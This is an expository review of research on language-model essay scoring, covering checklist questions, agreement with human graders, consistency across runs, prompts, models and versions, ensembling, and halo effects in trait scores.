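### Quoted evidence

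The experts and the model also marked the passages that supported their scores. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues compared examples where the two gave the same score, so wrong scores alone do not explain the differences below.

- **Introduction:** both selected the opening lines, but the model added text from after the introduction.
- **Transitions:** the expert marked single words and short phrases, such as "Gradually" and "Unlike", while the model marked whole sentences.
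- **Paragraph organization:** the expert selected the first paragraph, and the model selected six.
- **Missing conclusion:** the expert selected nothing, and the model selected the essay's paragraphs.
- **Strong conclusion:** both selected the entire conclusion.
- **Main points:** the two chose quite different passages, and both choices seemed reasonable.

The model's most common fault was quoting too much. A teacher can quickly check a claim about transitions if the software highlights four words, but gains little if it highlights most of the essay. Some questions also don't suit quotation, because paragraph order is a property of the whole text and no passage can prove that something is missing. The comparison uses only a handful of examples and doesn't measure overlap, so it can't establish how often each fault occurs.

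### Seven people check AnalyticScore's labels

Kim and colleagues tested a more concrete kind of question on the short answers in ASAP-SAS. AnalyticScore labels a student's answer as fully, partly or not at all paraphrasing a given statement. Seven people, including two of the researchers, used the same three labels on 50 pairs of answers and statements in each of three subject areas. All had PhD-level training and teaching experience, and each spent about three hours on the task.

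The table shows how well the annotators agreed with one another and how well three models agreed with the annotators' majority vote. The QWK figures are the midpoints of the published ranges.

| Subject | Alpha, seven people | GPT-4.1-mini, QWK | o4-mini, QWK | Trained Llama-3.1-8B, QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Informational texts | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
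| Literature | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Most of these values are far above those for GPT-4o mini on the eight essay questions, but they don't show that the models outperformed people. A majority vote of seven is steadier than any one person and so easier to agree with, and alpha and QWK are different measures.

Differences between the models are less certain than they look. The published confidence intervals are about 0.01 to 0.02 wide, which is implausibly narrow for 50 pairs. On literature, Llama agreed with people much better than o4-mini did, even though it had learned to label from o4-mini. Chance could explain much of that gap. AnalyticScore also predicted literature grades equally well (0.60) with GPT-4.1-mini's labels and with Llama's, although Llama's appeared far more accurate.

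The models matched people least well on the middle label, "partly". Kim and colleagues calculated F1 for each label, which is high only if a model gives the label to most of the cases people gave it to, and to few others. F1 was at least 0.87 for "not at all" but ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 for "partly". In science, GPT-4.1-mini used "partly" for about 13% of all pairs, compared with an estimated 4% for people.

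The definition of a partial match probably contributed to this. An answer counts as a partial match if it paraphrases the statement's main parts but not the whole statement, and people can reasonably disagree about which parts are the main ones. The scoring formula can learn to give an unreliable label little weight, but a student who reads that an answer "partly" made a point should trust that label less than the other two.

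### Why content checks agree better than judgements of quality

An answer either mentions bamboo or doesn't, but anyone rating transitions must decide where "medium" ends and "high" begins. Two people can notice the same transitions and still set that boundary in different places.

Baumartz and colleagues studied ratings of 631 written answers by German university students to four economics and four medical tasks. Human raters reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 medical criteria but only 5 of 31 economics criteria, counting each task's total as a criterion. The medical criteria mostly asked whether the student had named a particular diagnosis, test or treatment. On a task about breathing problems on Mount Everest, alpha was between 0.68 and 0.97 for seven questions about acute care. For the coherence of the whole answer, rated from 0 to 3, alpha ranged from 0.23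 to 0.64 across the eight tasks.

Doctoral students graded the medical answers and student assistants graded the economics ones, so the graders' training may explain part of the difference. Some apparently concrete questions also had low agreement, such as whether a student had identified the most likely alternative diagnosis for a toddler's ear infection, where alpha was only 0.12. Graders can still disagree on a yes/no question about content if they don't share a list of acceptable answers.

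For 91 of the 103 criteria, Baumartz and colleagues found at least one combination of open model and instruction that could replace a human grader without lowering the group's agreement. This result is weaker than it sounds because only about 15% of the replacements they tried met this standard, and they picked out the successful ones using the same student answers. The standard is also easier to meet on criteria where the humans barely agree.

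*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between content and language on school essays. It used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently a model and a human put pairs of essays in the same order. Tau is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On two ASAP tasks that ask students to respond to a text, GPT-4o's best set of instructions gave a tau of 0.70 and 0.68 for content but 0.64 and 0.55 for language. Llama-3.1-70B also had a higher tau for content than for language on both tasks. The human scores came from ASAP++, where one annotator scored most of the essays, so inconsistent human scoring of language could also produce the gap.

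The Pearson results suggest a way to make questions about structure more concrete. The scale for introductions runs from failing to introduce the topic, through stating it clearly, to an intriguing hook. Splitting this into two questions, first whether the essay has an introduction and then how effective it is, would let a teacher check the first answer quickly. Someone would still have to test whether GPT-4o mini answers the first question correctly, because it tends not to give zeros.

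### Are these the right questions?

Even correct answers are little use if the questions leave out what graders care about. The main studies of questions written by language models concern chatbot responses, not student essays.

In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) compared model-written criteria with human-written ones on health and research questions. For the health questions, physicians had listed what a good response should include or avoid. Qwen3-14B, an open model, wrote its own list, either from the user's question alone or after receiving human-written lists for similar questions. Software then counted the criteria that had a counterpart on the other list.

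| | From the question alone | With lists for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human criteria the model missed | 56% | 41% |
| Model criteria with no human counterpart | 56% | 42% |
| Pairs of model criteria that repeated each other | 13% | 17% |

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. With a looser definition, only 9% of the criteria in the first column lacked a human counterpart. In one example, the user was in labor at a rural health post without a surgical unit. The physicians wanted the response to name likely complications, such as a prolapsed umbilical cord, and to advise working with the staff to arrange transport. Qwen, given only the question, missed these specifics and wrote more general criteria, such as not downplaying the urgency of complications.

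Dhole and Agichtein also scored the same physician-written responses with both lists, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.43. The lists for similar questions raised it to as much as 0.55, but they also led Qwen to repeat requirements, for example by rewarding advice to transfer the patient and separately penalizing its absence. In essay scoring, a plain average would count such a requirement twice.

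In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models use criteria to choose the better of two chatbot responses. The models chose correctly about 58% of the time with criteria they had written themselves, and human-written criteria raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The models tended to miss requirements that the user hadn't stated, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people. Zhang and colleagues deliberately collected difficult pairs, in many of which the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap in accuracy may be smaller on ordinary responses.

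Essay scorers such as TRATES have an easier task because the model starts from a rubric that people have written and only has to break its criteria into questions. The model can still miss expectations that experienced graders share but the rubric doesn't mention. Comparing its questions with a teacher's list would reveal gaps and repetitions before anyone grades an essay.

### Which checklist items track human judgement?

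A sensible question may still fail to bring a model's scores closer to human scores. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested this by removing yes/no items one at a time. GPT-4o had written the checklists, and Qwen2.5-7B used them to evaluate chatbot responses that people had also rated. For each item, they calculated

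effect of removal = |human score − score with all items| − |human score − score without the item|

A positive result means that removing the item brought the model's scores closer to people's. In checklists that had made the model's scores worse overall, about 41% of the items in one dataset and 42% in the other had positive results, although most of the effects were small.

About 60% of the helpful items restated a key requirement of the user's request, and about 30% covered something important that the request hadn't mentioned. Surprisingly, Furuhashi and colleagues judged over 85% of the harmful items they examined to be usable, and 77% of those overlapped with criteria that people had written.

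They take this as a sign that human ratings are subjective and inconsistent. The ratings in one of the datasets support that view, since expert raters' scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier requests and 0.52 on the harder ones. But a good item can also do harm if a small model answers it incorrectly or gives it too much weight in the final score. The experiment can't distinguish these causes because it didn't compare the model's answer to each item with a person's. A low weight on a question in an essay scorer is ambiguous in the same way, so it isn't enough reason to delete the question.

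### Rewording questions where people and models disagree

van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, used wrong answers to find badly worded questions. Their texts were research articles, which experts had assessed with a checklist of 21 yes/no items about statistical reporting. Five models answered the same items. Average accuracy ranged from about 10% on one item to nearly 100% on others.

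Many errors came from unclear wording. One item asked whether an article reported group sizes for every statistical model its authors had tested. The language models often answered yes after finding the sizes for one, while the experts required all of them. Van der Kuil and colleagues split this item into two, one about the final statistical model and one about all those tested. They also added examples to vague items and dropped four items. The table shows the results on 38 articles about post-traumatic stress. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on the individual answers, corrected for chance, and the rank correlation compares the articles' total scores.

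| Model | Kappa, before | Kappa, after | Rank correlation, before | Rank correlation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Magistral Small | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

With the revised checklist, every model agreed more closely with the experts on the individual answers. Some of this improvement would have occurred without rewording any items, because dropping items with poor agreement raises the average. The researchers also used the same articles to find the problems and to measure the improvement. Kappa was similar on two new sets of articles, at 0.41 to 0.72, but they didn't test the old checklist on those.

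After the revision, GPT-5 mini had the most accurate answers, but its total scores matched the experts' ranking of the articles less closely than before. With only 38 articles, that drop could be due to chance. It is still worth checking answers and totals separately, since one can improve while the other gets worse.

Rewording questions wherever several models disagree would take less work, because nobody would have to answer them by hand. Han and Kim (2026) tried this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue. On the summaries, rewording the disputed criteria raised alpha among the models by 0.07, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two sets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

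Huynh and colleagues tested a different revision on student essays. They still used a separate call for each trait but added three scored example essays and more context about the task. These changes raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scores (tau) on all 13 combinations of trait and writing task, by an average of 0.05. Llama-3.1-70B's agreement did not improve on average, and on word choice it fell from 0.55 to 0.51. A school would therefore have to test each revision with the model it plans to use.

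To check the questions and the model's answers, two teachers could separately answer every sub-question for a sample of essays before seeing what the model answered. If the teachers disagree, the question probably needs clearer wording. If they agree but the model gives a different answer, the model may need examples or may be unable to answer the question. The sample should include enough very weak and very strong essays to show whether the model avoids the ends of the scale. The teachers should test any new wording on fresh essays. Fifty essays give only a rough estimate. If the model matches the teachers' agreed answer on 40 of them, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

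## Repeated scoring: consistency across runs, models and versions

Comparing a model's answers with teachers' answers tests the scorer only as it was on that occasion. The same essay can get a different grade later for four reasons:

- the same model answers differently when it runs again
- someone rewords the instruction
- the school switches to a different model
- the developer releases a new version of the model

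Different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. Averaging several runs reduces random variation, for example, but it doesn't help when a new model version grades more harshly than the old one.

### An audit of 12 models

Sunkavalli (2026) measured all four effects in *LLM Judges as Raters* and fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The main test used 977 practice essays that students had sent to online correction services while preparing for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored every essay three times. In each reply, the model scored the five official competencies from 0 to 200, and the grade was their sum, from 0 to 1000. This is a coarse form of decomposed scoring, with equal weights and all the questions in one call. Eleven of the models also gave overall scores to 1,400 ASAP essays.

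Every model scored every essay, so Sunkavalli could estimate how much of the variation in the ENEM grades came from each source. The last column of the table converts the published variances into standard deviations.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same task | 56.7% | 117 |
| Differences between writing tasks | 3.5% | 29 |
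| Overall severity of each model | 16.7% | 64 |
| Severity that depends on the writing task | 1.0% | 16 |
| Models ranking essays differently | 14.3% | 59 |
| Differences between runs | 7.8% | 43 |

The 57% consists of differences between essays that appear in all the models' scores. Not all of it reflects writing quality, because models can make the same mistake. The 14% arises when one model scores essay A above essay B and another scores B above A. Adding a constant to a model's scores corrects for severity but not for this disagreement.

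The variances also show how much a student's grade depends on luck. The typical gap between two grades for the same essay is the square root of twice the variance from the sources that differ:

- one model, two runs: √(2 × 1,877) = 61 points
- two models, one run each: √(2 × 9,641) = 139 points
- two models, after correcting each for overall severity: √(2 × 5,593) = 106 points
- two models, after that correction and averaging many runs: √(2 × 3,716) = 86 points

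Even a second run of the same model typically changes the total by about 60 points, or one and a half steps on a competency, where each step is worth 40 points.

### The same model run twice

Sunkavalli measured how far repeated runs would reproduce a model's scores with

φ(k) = variance between essays / (variance between essays + variance between runs / k)

where k is the number of runs averaged. With the average figures above, φ is 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for three. Nine of the 12 models reached 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two.

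Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The audit used a temperature of 0.7. Lowering it to 0 removed 38% to 100% of the variation, depending on the model, and changed average scores by no more than 9 points. A school that wants repeatable grades should try a temperature of 0 before paying for extra runs.

Small differences can still matter near a grade boundary. In March 2026, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each mark 165 psychology assignments from three British universities five times at a temperature of 0. The marks were almost identical from run to run, but the degree class stayed the same for only 87% of assignments with the least stable model, compared with 99% with the most stable.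 Answers to sub-questions can change too. In the Pearson study, GPT-4o mini's scores matched between two runs at least 74% of the time.

Repeated runs of the same model can agree on a wrong score because they share errors. On four ASAP tasks, Sunkavalli compared the models' errors with the typical gap between two trained graders. The best model's error was smaller than that gap on only one task (2.63 points against 2.74). On another, it was almost twice as large as the gap (3.54 points against 1.88).

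### Rewording the instruction

How harshly a model grades can depend on the rubric's wording. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the models kept nearly the same order from harshest to most lenient (a Kendall's tau of 0.89). With the English rubrics for ASAP, tau was only 0.56, so a model that was harsh compared with the others under one wording could be lenient under another.

Severity also changed when the models gave the ENEM essays one overall score instead of five. Some became harsher and others more lenient, by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A teacher who switches from direct to decomposed scoring therefore can't reuse the old severity correction, even for the same model.

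Corsi and colleagues tried 27 instructions on about 150 of their 761 assignments. The instructions varied in how much of the rubric they included, whether they stated how often each grade normally occurs, and whether the model marked directly, went criterion by criterion, or chose a degree class first. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 percentage points depending on the instruction, Claude's from 10.5 to 11.7 and GPT's from 8.8 to 9.5. A different instruction worked best for each model. Including the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points and made almost no difference to the other two.

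The best instruction also varied between universities, but much of that variation could be chance, because there were only 27 to 87 complete assignments from each. A teacher with a small sample may also be unable to find the best wording.

Such changes also affect answers to yes/no questions. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash check college students' chemistry answers against 27 yes/no criteria, first with no examples and then with five. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, as 54 of the 819 decisions changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. Some of those decisions would probably have changed on a second run with the same prompt. But a student comparing the two reports could see the same answer marked as meeting a criterion in one and missing it in the other.

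### Switching to a different model

The models in the audit differed most in how severely they graded. Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays an average of 30 points above the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. The human scores are an uncertain baseline because they came from correction services rather than a panel of trained graders, but the 219-point gap between the two models doesn't depend on them.

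Human graders with shared training differ far less than the models do. The two trained graders for each ASAP task differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. This comparison favors the humans because there were only two per task, and the gap between extremes grows with the number of graders. After adjusting for this, the spread among the models was still 8 to 15 times as large as the spread among the humans.

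Correlation with human scores would not have revealed these differences in severity. All 12 models correlated with the human ENEM scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, including the most lenient (0.50) and the harshest (0.53). Correcting for severity also didn't detectably change which models agreed best with people. Severity matters more when using a model's scores, especially where there is a pass mark, than when choosing a model.

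Sunkavalli illustrated this with a pass mark of 600 and Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models. Of all the essays, 56% passed on the human scores but failed on the model's. Adding a constant, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, to the model's scores reduced this to 10%, but 16% of essays now passed on the model's scores and failed on the human ones. More than a quarter of the students would still have received a different result from the one the human scores gave.

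Correcting the models' scores with even a few human-scored essays reduces the error. Across the models, the typical error on new essays was 191 points without correction, 167 with a constant estimated from 10 essays, and 160 with one estimated from 100. Fitting a straight line to the 100 essays, which also adjusts the spread of the scores, reduced the error to 154. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 essays because the remaining error was due to disagreements about individual essays.

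### Do narrower questions make models agree?

The strongest evidence that they do comes from *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024). People chose the qualities to assess and wrote initial yes/no questions about them, and GPT-4o expanded and filtered the list. A text's score for each quality was the proportion of questions answered yes. Twelve models, all released in 2024, applied these checklists to AI-written news summaries and chatbot replies. The table shows how closely models of similar size agreed, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, when they used the checklists and when they used G-Eval, an established method in which the model rates each quality on a numerical scale.

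| Models | Summaries, rating scale | Summaries, yes/no | Chatbot replies, rating scale | Chatbot replies, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (70–123 billion parameters) | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Medium (22–32 billion) | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Small (7–9 billion) | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 models | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. On the chatbot replies, Fleiss's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, rose only from 0.51 to 0.67 for the large models and from 0.50 to 0.54 for OpenAI's. Lee, Kim and colleagues report that having only two possible answers doesn't by itself explain the gain.

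Agreement with people improved less consistently. With yes/no questions, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries rose from 0.32 to 0.50. Mistral-Large, which was already the best model with the rating scale, rose from 0.52 to 0.55. On the chatbot replies, Mistral-Small's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that checklists don't always improve a model's evaluations.

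*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports a similar gain on a harder task, grading AI-written answers to unsolved biomedical questions. For each question, a model wrote five to eight criteria, such as a fact the answer should mention or an uncertainty it should acknowledge. Jeong froze the list so that every judge model used the same criteria. The judges marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met (1, 0.5 or 0), and the score was a weighted average of these marks. Compared with free-form ratings of a few broad qualities, the frozen checklist raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82. Jeong has not yet compared these scores with those of human experts, so the judges could be making the same errors.

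Essay scoring may gain less from either approach. A school rubric is already more specific than a request to rate "coherence", and a system like TRATES already uses the same questions for every student on a task. TRATES also uses models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the size for which yes/no questions improved agreement least in CheckEval. Student essays are often uneven, and Lee, Kim and colleagues warn that a yes or no may not suit longer texts, where the first half can be clear and the second half confused.

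The few tests on student work gave mixed results. Marking criterion by criterion reduced the error of Gemini 3 Flash in the British study, but Claude Opus 4.6 did better when it chose a degree class first, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. Baumartz and colleagues wrote separate instructions for two of the criteria they applied to German students' arguments about energy saving. The best agreement with human graders rose slightly for coherence, but when counting arguments, no model could replace a grader without lowering the group's agreement, whichever of the instructions it used. The frozen list of questions is the part of the method most likely to carry over, because models that write their own questions can disagree about what to ask as well as about the answers.

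### Combining several models

Averaging the scores of several models helps to the extent that their errors differ. If three models have errors of the same size s, and the errors correlate at r, then

typical error of the average = s × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

Averaging the scores of three models cuts the typical error by 42% if their errors are unrelated. In the British study, the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.78 even after Corsi and colleagues allowed for the human mark. At a correlation of 0.76, averaging three models cuts the typical error by only 8%.

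A weighted average of the three models performed about as well as the best single model at each university. Its QWK was 0.607 against 0.609 at Cambridge, 0.344 against 0.334 at Manchester Metropolitan, and 0.420 against 0.409 at Nottingham, and none of these differences was statistically significant. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, where independent errors would have produced 19%. They marked weak work too high and strong work too low, and averaging can't remove this shared tendency. Some of the shared error may come from the human markers, since each assignment had only one official mark. If that mark was too low, all three models would appear too generous.

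Averaging the models' scores protects a school from choosing the worst model. No single model was best at all three universities, while the average was always close to the best. But agreement among the models is a poor guide to accuracy, since it was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where their scores matched the human marks least well.

A majority vote among models of different quality can be less accurate than the best model alone. On 80 artificial chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label on 60.4% of criteria, GPT-5.4-nano on 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B on 19.4%, while a vote among the three matched it on 57.1%. Voting among three or five runs of the same model raised Gemini's agreement by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1. They tested each setup only once, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

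Averaging helped more in Rangel and Davalos's test on ASAP 2.0, but partly because it gave the scores a finer scale. A formula that adds up many answers already has a finer scale. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that majority voting mostly improved scores on French essays. The votes came from models trained on different samples of graded essays, which may have made their errors less alike.

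Baumartz and colleagues use "ensemble" to mean choosing, for each criterion, the model and instruction that agree best with the human graders, rather than averaging. Llama 3.3 70B was the most frequent choice in both economics and medicine, but the best instructions differed. Including a transcript of the graders' training session often worked well in economics, while asking about the criteria one after another often worked well in medicine. The lists of the ten best combinations for two different criteria overlapped by only 0.36 on average, where 1 would mean identical lists.

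This suggests that a decomposed scorer could benefit from using different models for different questions, though Baumartz and colleagues didn't test their choices on new student answers. They also found that models could replace two human graders without lowering the group's agreement on 93 of the 103 criteria, compared with 89 when replacing one in the same experiment. Models tend to agree with one another more than people do, so adding more of them to the group can raise agreement without making the scores more accurate. A scorer built from several models also has more parts that can change.

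### New versions of the same model

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models. In the table, a negative change means the newer model was harsher on the ENEM essays. QWK is the average over the five competencies.

| Change of model | Change in average grade, points | QWK with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
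| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes in severity were too large to be due to chance. They followed no pattern, since one Sonnet update made the grades more lenient and the next made them much harsher. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams, its scores would have fallen by 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores even if the students wrote equally well both times, and teachers might have mistaken this for a real decline.

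Agreement with human scores, measured by QWK, also changed detectably in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had expected updates to change severity but not agreement. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, so the study can't separate changes to a model from changes in how the service runs it.

A school can detect such shifts without new human scores by having both versions grade the same essays. The test compares the average change with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by the square root of the number of essays. In simulations with 20 essays, the test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. The standard deviation of individual changes ranged from 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. Even at 47 points, the standard error is 10.5 points with 20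 essays and 4.7 with 100.

A school may no longer have access to both versions when it needs them. Amazon's service withdrew access to Sonnet 4 partway through the audit, so only 11 models scored the ASAP essays. It is safer to store the old model's answers for a fixed set of essays while that model is still available.

### Replacing the model behind a fitted formula

A regression adds a further complication because its weights fit one particular model's answers. Suppose the formula is a weighted sum, and the new model's answers to question j are higher than the old model's by an average of dⱼ. The average grade then changes by

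Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ

The organization formula from the worked example gives the order of ideas a weight of 0.4 and the connections between them a weight of 0.3. If a new model rates both half a level lower on average, the average grade falls by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 2. Raising the formula's constant by 0.35 restores the average.

Changes in different answers can also cancel out. If the new model rates the order of ideas 0.3 levels lower and the connections 0.4 levels higher, the average grade stays the same. But students would receive different advice about what to revise, and individual grades could rise or fall. Checking only the final grades could miss this, so a school should also compare the two models' answers to each question.

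No constant can correct the formula if the new model ranks essays differently on a question. Each weight reflects how well the old model's answers predicted human scores, and the new model's answers may predict them better or worse. In Bruno and Becker's formulas, for example, the conclusion counted for far more with GPT-4o mini than with Gemma, so using one model's weights with the other's answers would give the conclusion far too much or too little influence. Systems that include word counts and similar features would change less, because ordinary software computes those features the same way whichever language model is used.

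Re-checking the scorer after a model change requires a stored set of essays with human scores and the old model's answers. The new model should answer the same questions, with the same wording, because the old weights apply only to those questions. The school can then compare the two models' answers question by question, refit the weights on some of the essays and test the new formula on the rest, paying particular attention to grades near a pass mark.

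The human scores can be reused, so the main requirement is computing time. At the speed reported for TRATES, answering 93 questions about each of 100 essays would take about 35 minutes on one graphics card. In the audit, 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove the false 133-point decline, with an error of up to 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. That test adjusted only the total grade. Refitting separate weights for 15 or 20 questions would probably take several hundred essays, though ridge regression would reduce the number somewhat.

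Corsi and colleagues recommend repeating local checks whenever the model changes, because results from one university didn't carry over to another even with the same models. A school can avoid forced model changes by running an open model from a saved copy, as TRATES allows, but it would keep that model's errors until it upgraded.

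## Whether separate questions get separate answers

Decomposed scoring depends on the model judging an essay's transitions when it is asked about transitions. The model may instead base every answer on how good the essay seems overall. This halo effect makes a breakdown by trait look informative when it isn't.

Suppose an essay deserves a 3 for ideas, a 1 for grammar and a 2 overall, on a scale from 1 to 3. If the model bases each rating 80% on overall quality and 20% on the trait, it rates ideas 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and grammar 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Both round to "medium", so the student doesn't learn that grammar is the problem. Their average is still 2, the correct grade, so comparing it with a human grade wouldn't show that the trait ratings are wrong.

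Students who organize their ideas well often have good grammar too, so answers about the two can rise and fall together even if the grader is unbiased. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) distinguishes true halo, which comes from real overlap between traits, from illusory halo, which comes from the grader's bias. Both produce similar scores across traits, so a high correlation alone can't show how much of the similarity comes from bias.

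### Averaging answers that share errors

As with averaging several models, combining many answers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If each of k answers has error variance s², and the errors of any two answers correlate at r, then the sum of the answers contains k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by k² gives the error variance of their average:

(s²/k)(1 + (k − 1)r)

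The previous section's formula for averaging three models is the square root of this one with k = 3. The table shows the error variance of the average as a percentage of s².

| Number of answers | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 55% | 82% |
| 100 | 1% | 26% | 51% | 80% |

When each answer's error has variance s² and each pair of errors has correlation r, averaging ten answers reduces the error variance to 10% of s² if r is 0, but only to 55% if r is 0.5. That is more than the 50% left by averaging two answers with uncorrelated errors. Adding questions can't reduce the variance below rs², so when errors are strongly correlated, a scorer with 100 questions is barely better than one with ten.

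Errors shared across traits do less damage to comparisons between traits than to the grade. If a model rates everything about an essay one level too low, the grade is wrong, but the student's weakest trait is still the weakest. In the example of the essay with good ideas and bad grammar, the grade was right but the comparison was useless. A scorer's grades and its trait-by-trait breakdowns therefore need separate tests.

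### Asking about a trait or about the whole essay

Models' scores on different criteria can be almost interchangeable. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate chatbot responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, all in one reply. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real ("true halo"), since a better chatbot is likely to be both more correct and more complete.

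The same models also gave an overall verdict, which was often only weakly related to their own ratings. The five ratings explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts, but only about 10% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's with its reasoning mode off. Using a formula to calculate the verdict from the ratings avoids this second problem.

The most detailed evidence on student writing comes from Bannò and colleagues, who compared trait scores with overall scores. They asked the model about each trait in a separate call and averaged the possible scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the model's probability for each. The table shows how well the resulting rankings correlated with the human reference scores on three of the ten traits. The first figure in each cell is for an instruction that asked about the trait, and the second is for one that asked only for an overall score.

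| Scorer | Complexity of language | Logic | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.72 |
| One human grader | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.75 |

GPT-4.1's overall score predicted human scores on all three traits better than its trait scores did, though Llama's trait scores were better predictors for complexity and logic. A high correlation with human trait scores is therefore weak evidence that a model has judged the trait, because a scorer that ignored the question and always rated the whole essay could also correlate highly.

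GPT-4.1 evidently did, however, judge willingness to communicate separately from its overall impression. If it had simply repeated that impression, the figure would have been about 0.91 rather than 0.34. But its answers differed from those of the human graders. The rubric mentions the amount of writing, the number of ideas and the use of words such as "definitely", and adds that a weak writer can be very willing to communicate. GPT-4.1 may have applied this description more literally than the human graders did, or it may have applied it badly.

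### Measuring each student's profile

Bannò and colleagues therefore propose a test that an overall impression can't pass. It asks whether a scorer can find each student's own strengths and weaknesses, regardless of how the student compares with others. The calculation has four steps:

1. Standardize the reference scores for each trait, so that zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which an essay is above or below average on trait i.
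2. Average the essay's ten standardized scores to get μ.
3. Calculate Δᵢ = μ − zᵢ, which is positive when the student does worse on trait i than on the others.
4. Call the trait a relative weakness if Δᵢ is at least one standard deviation of Δᵢ across all essays, and a relative strength if it is at least that far below zero.

For example, a strong student with an average of 1.2 and a score of 0.5 for logic has a Δ of 0.7. If the standard deviation of Δ for logic is 0.4, logic is a relative weakness, even though the student is better at it than most of the class. The same calculation on a model's scores gives a Δ for each trait. If those scores reflected only an overall impression, each student would have the same standardized score on every trait, so every Δ would be zero.

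The researchers scored the results with F₀.₅, which combines precision (the share of flagged traits that are correct) with recall (the share of real strengths or weaknesses that the scorer flags):

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The score gives more weight to precision because telling students about a weakness they don't have could mislead them. Flagging every essay would score about 12 out of 100 after adjusting for how common each kind of feedback is.

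| Scorer | Relative weaknesses | Relative strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| One human grader | 31.4 | 34.6 |
| Average of two graders | 37.2 | 38.6 |
| Average of three graders | 46.5 | 47.8 |

The models did about as well as one human grader and worse than two. So their trait scores contained some information beyond an overall impression, but a student should treat a single model's profile as tentative, just like a single teacher's.

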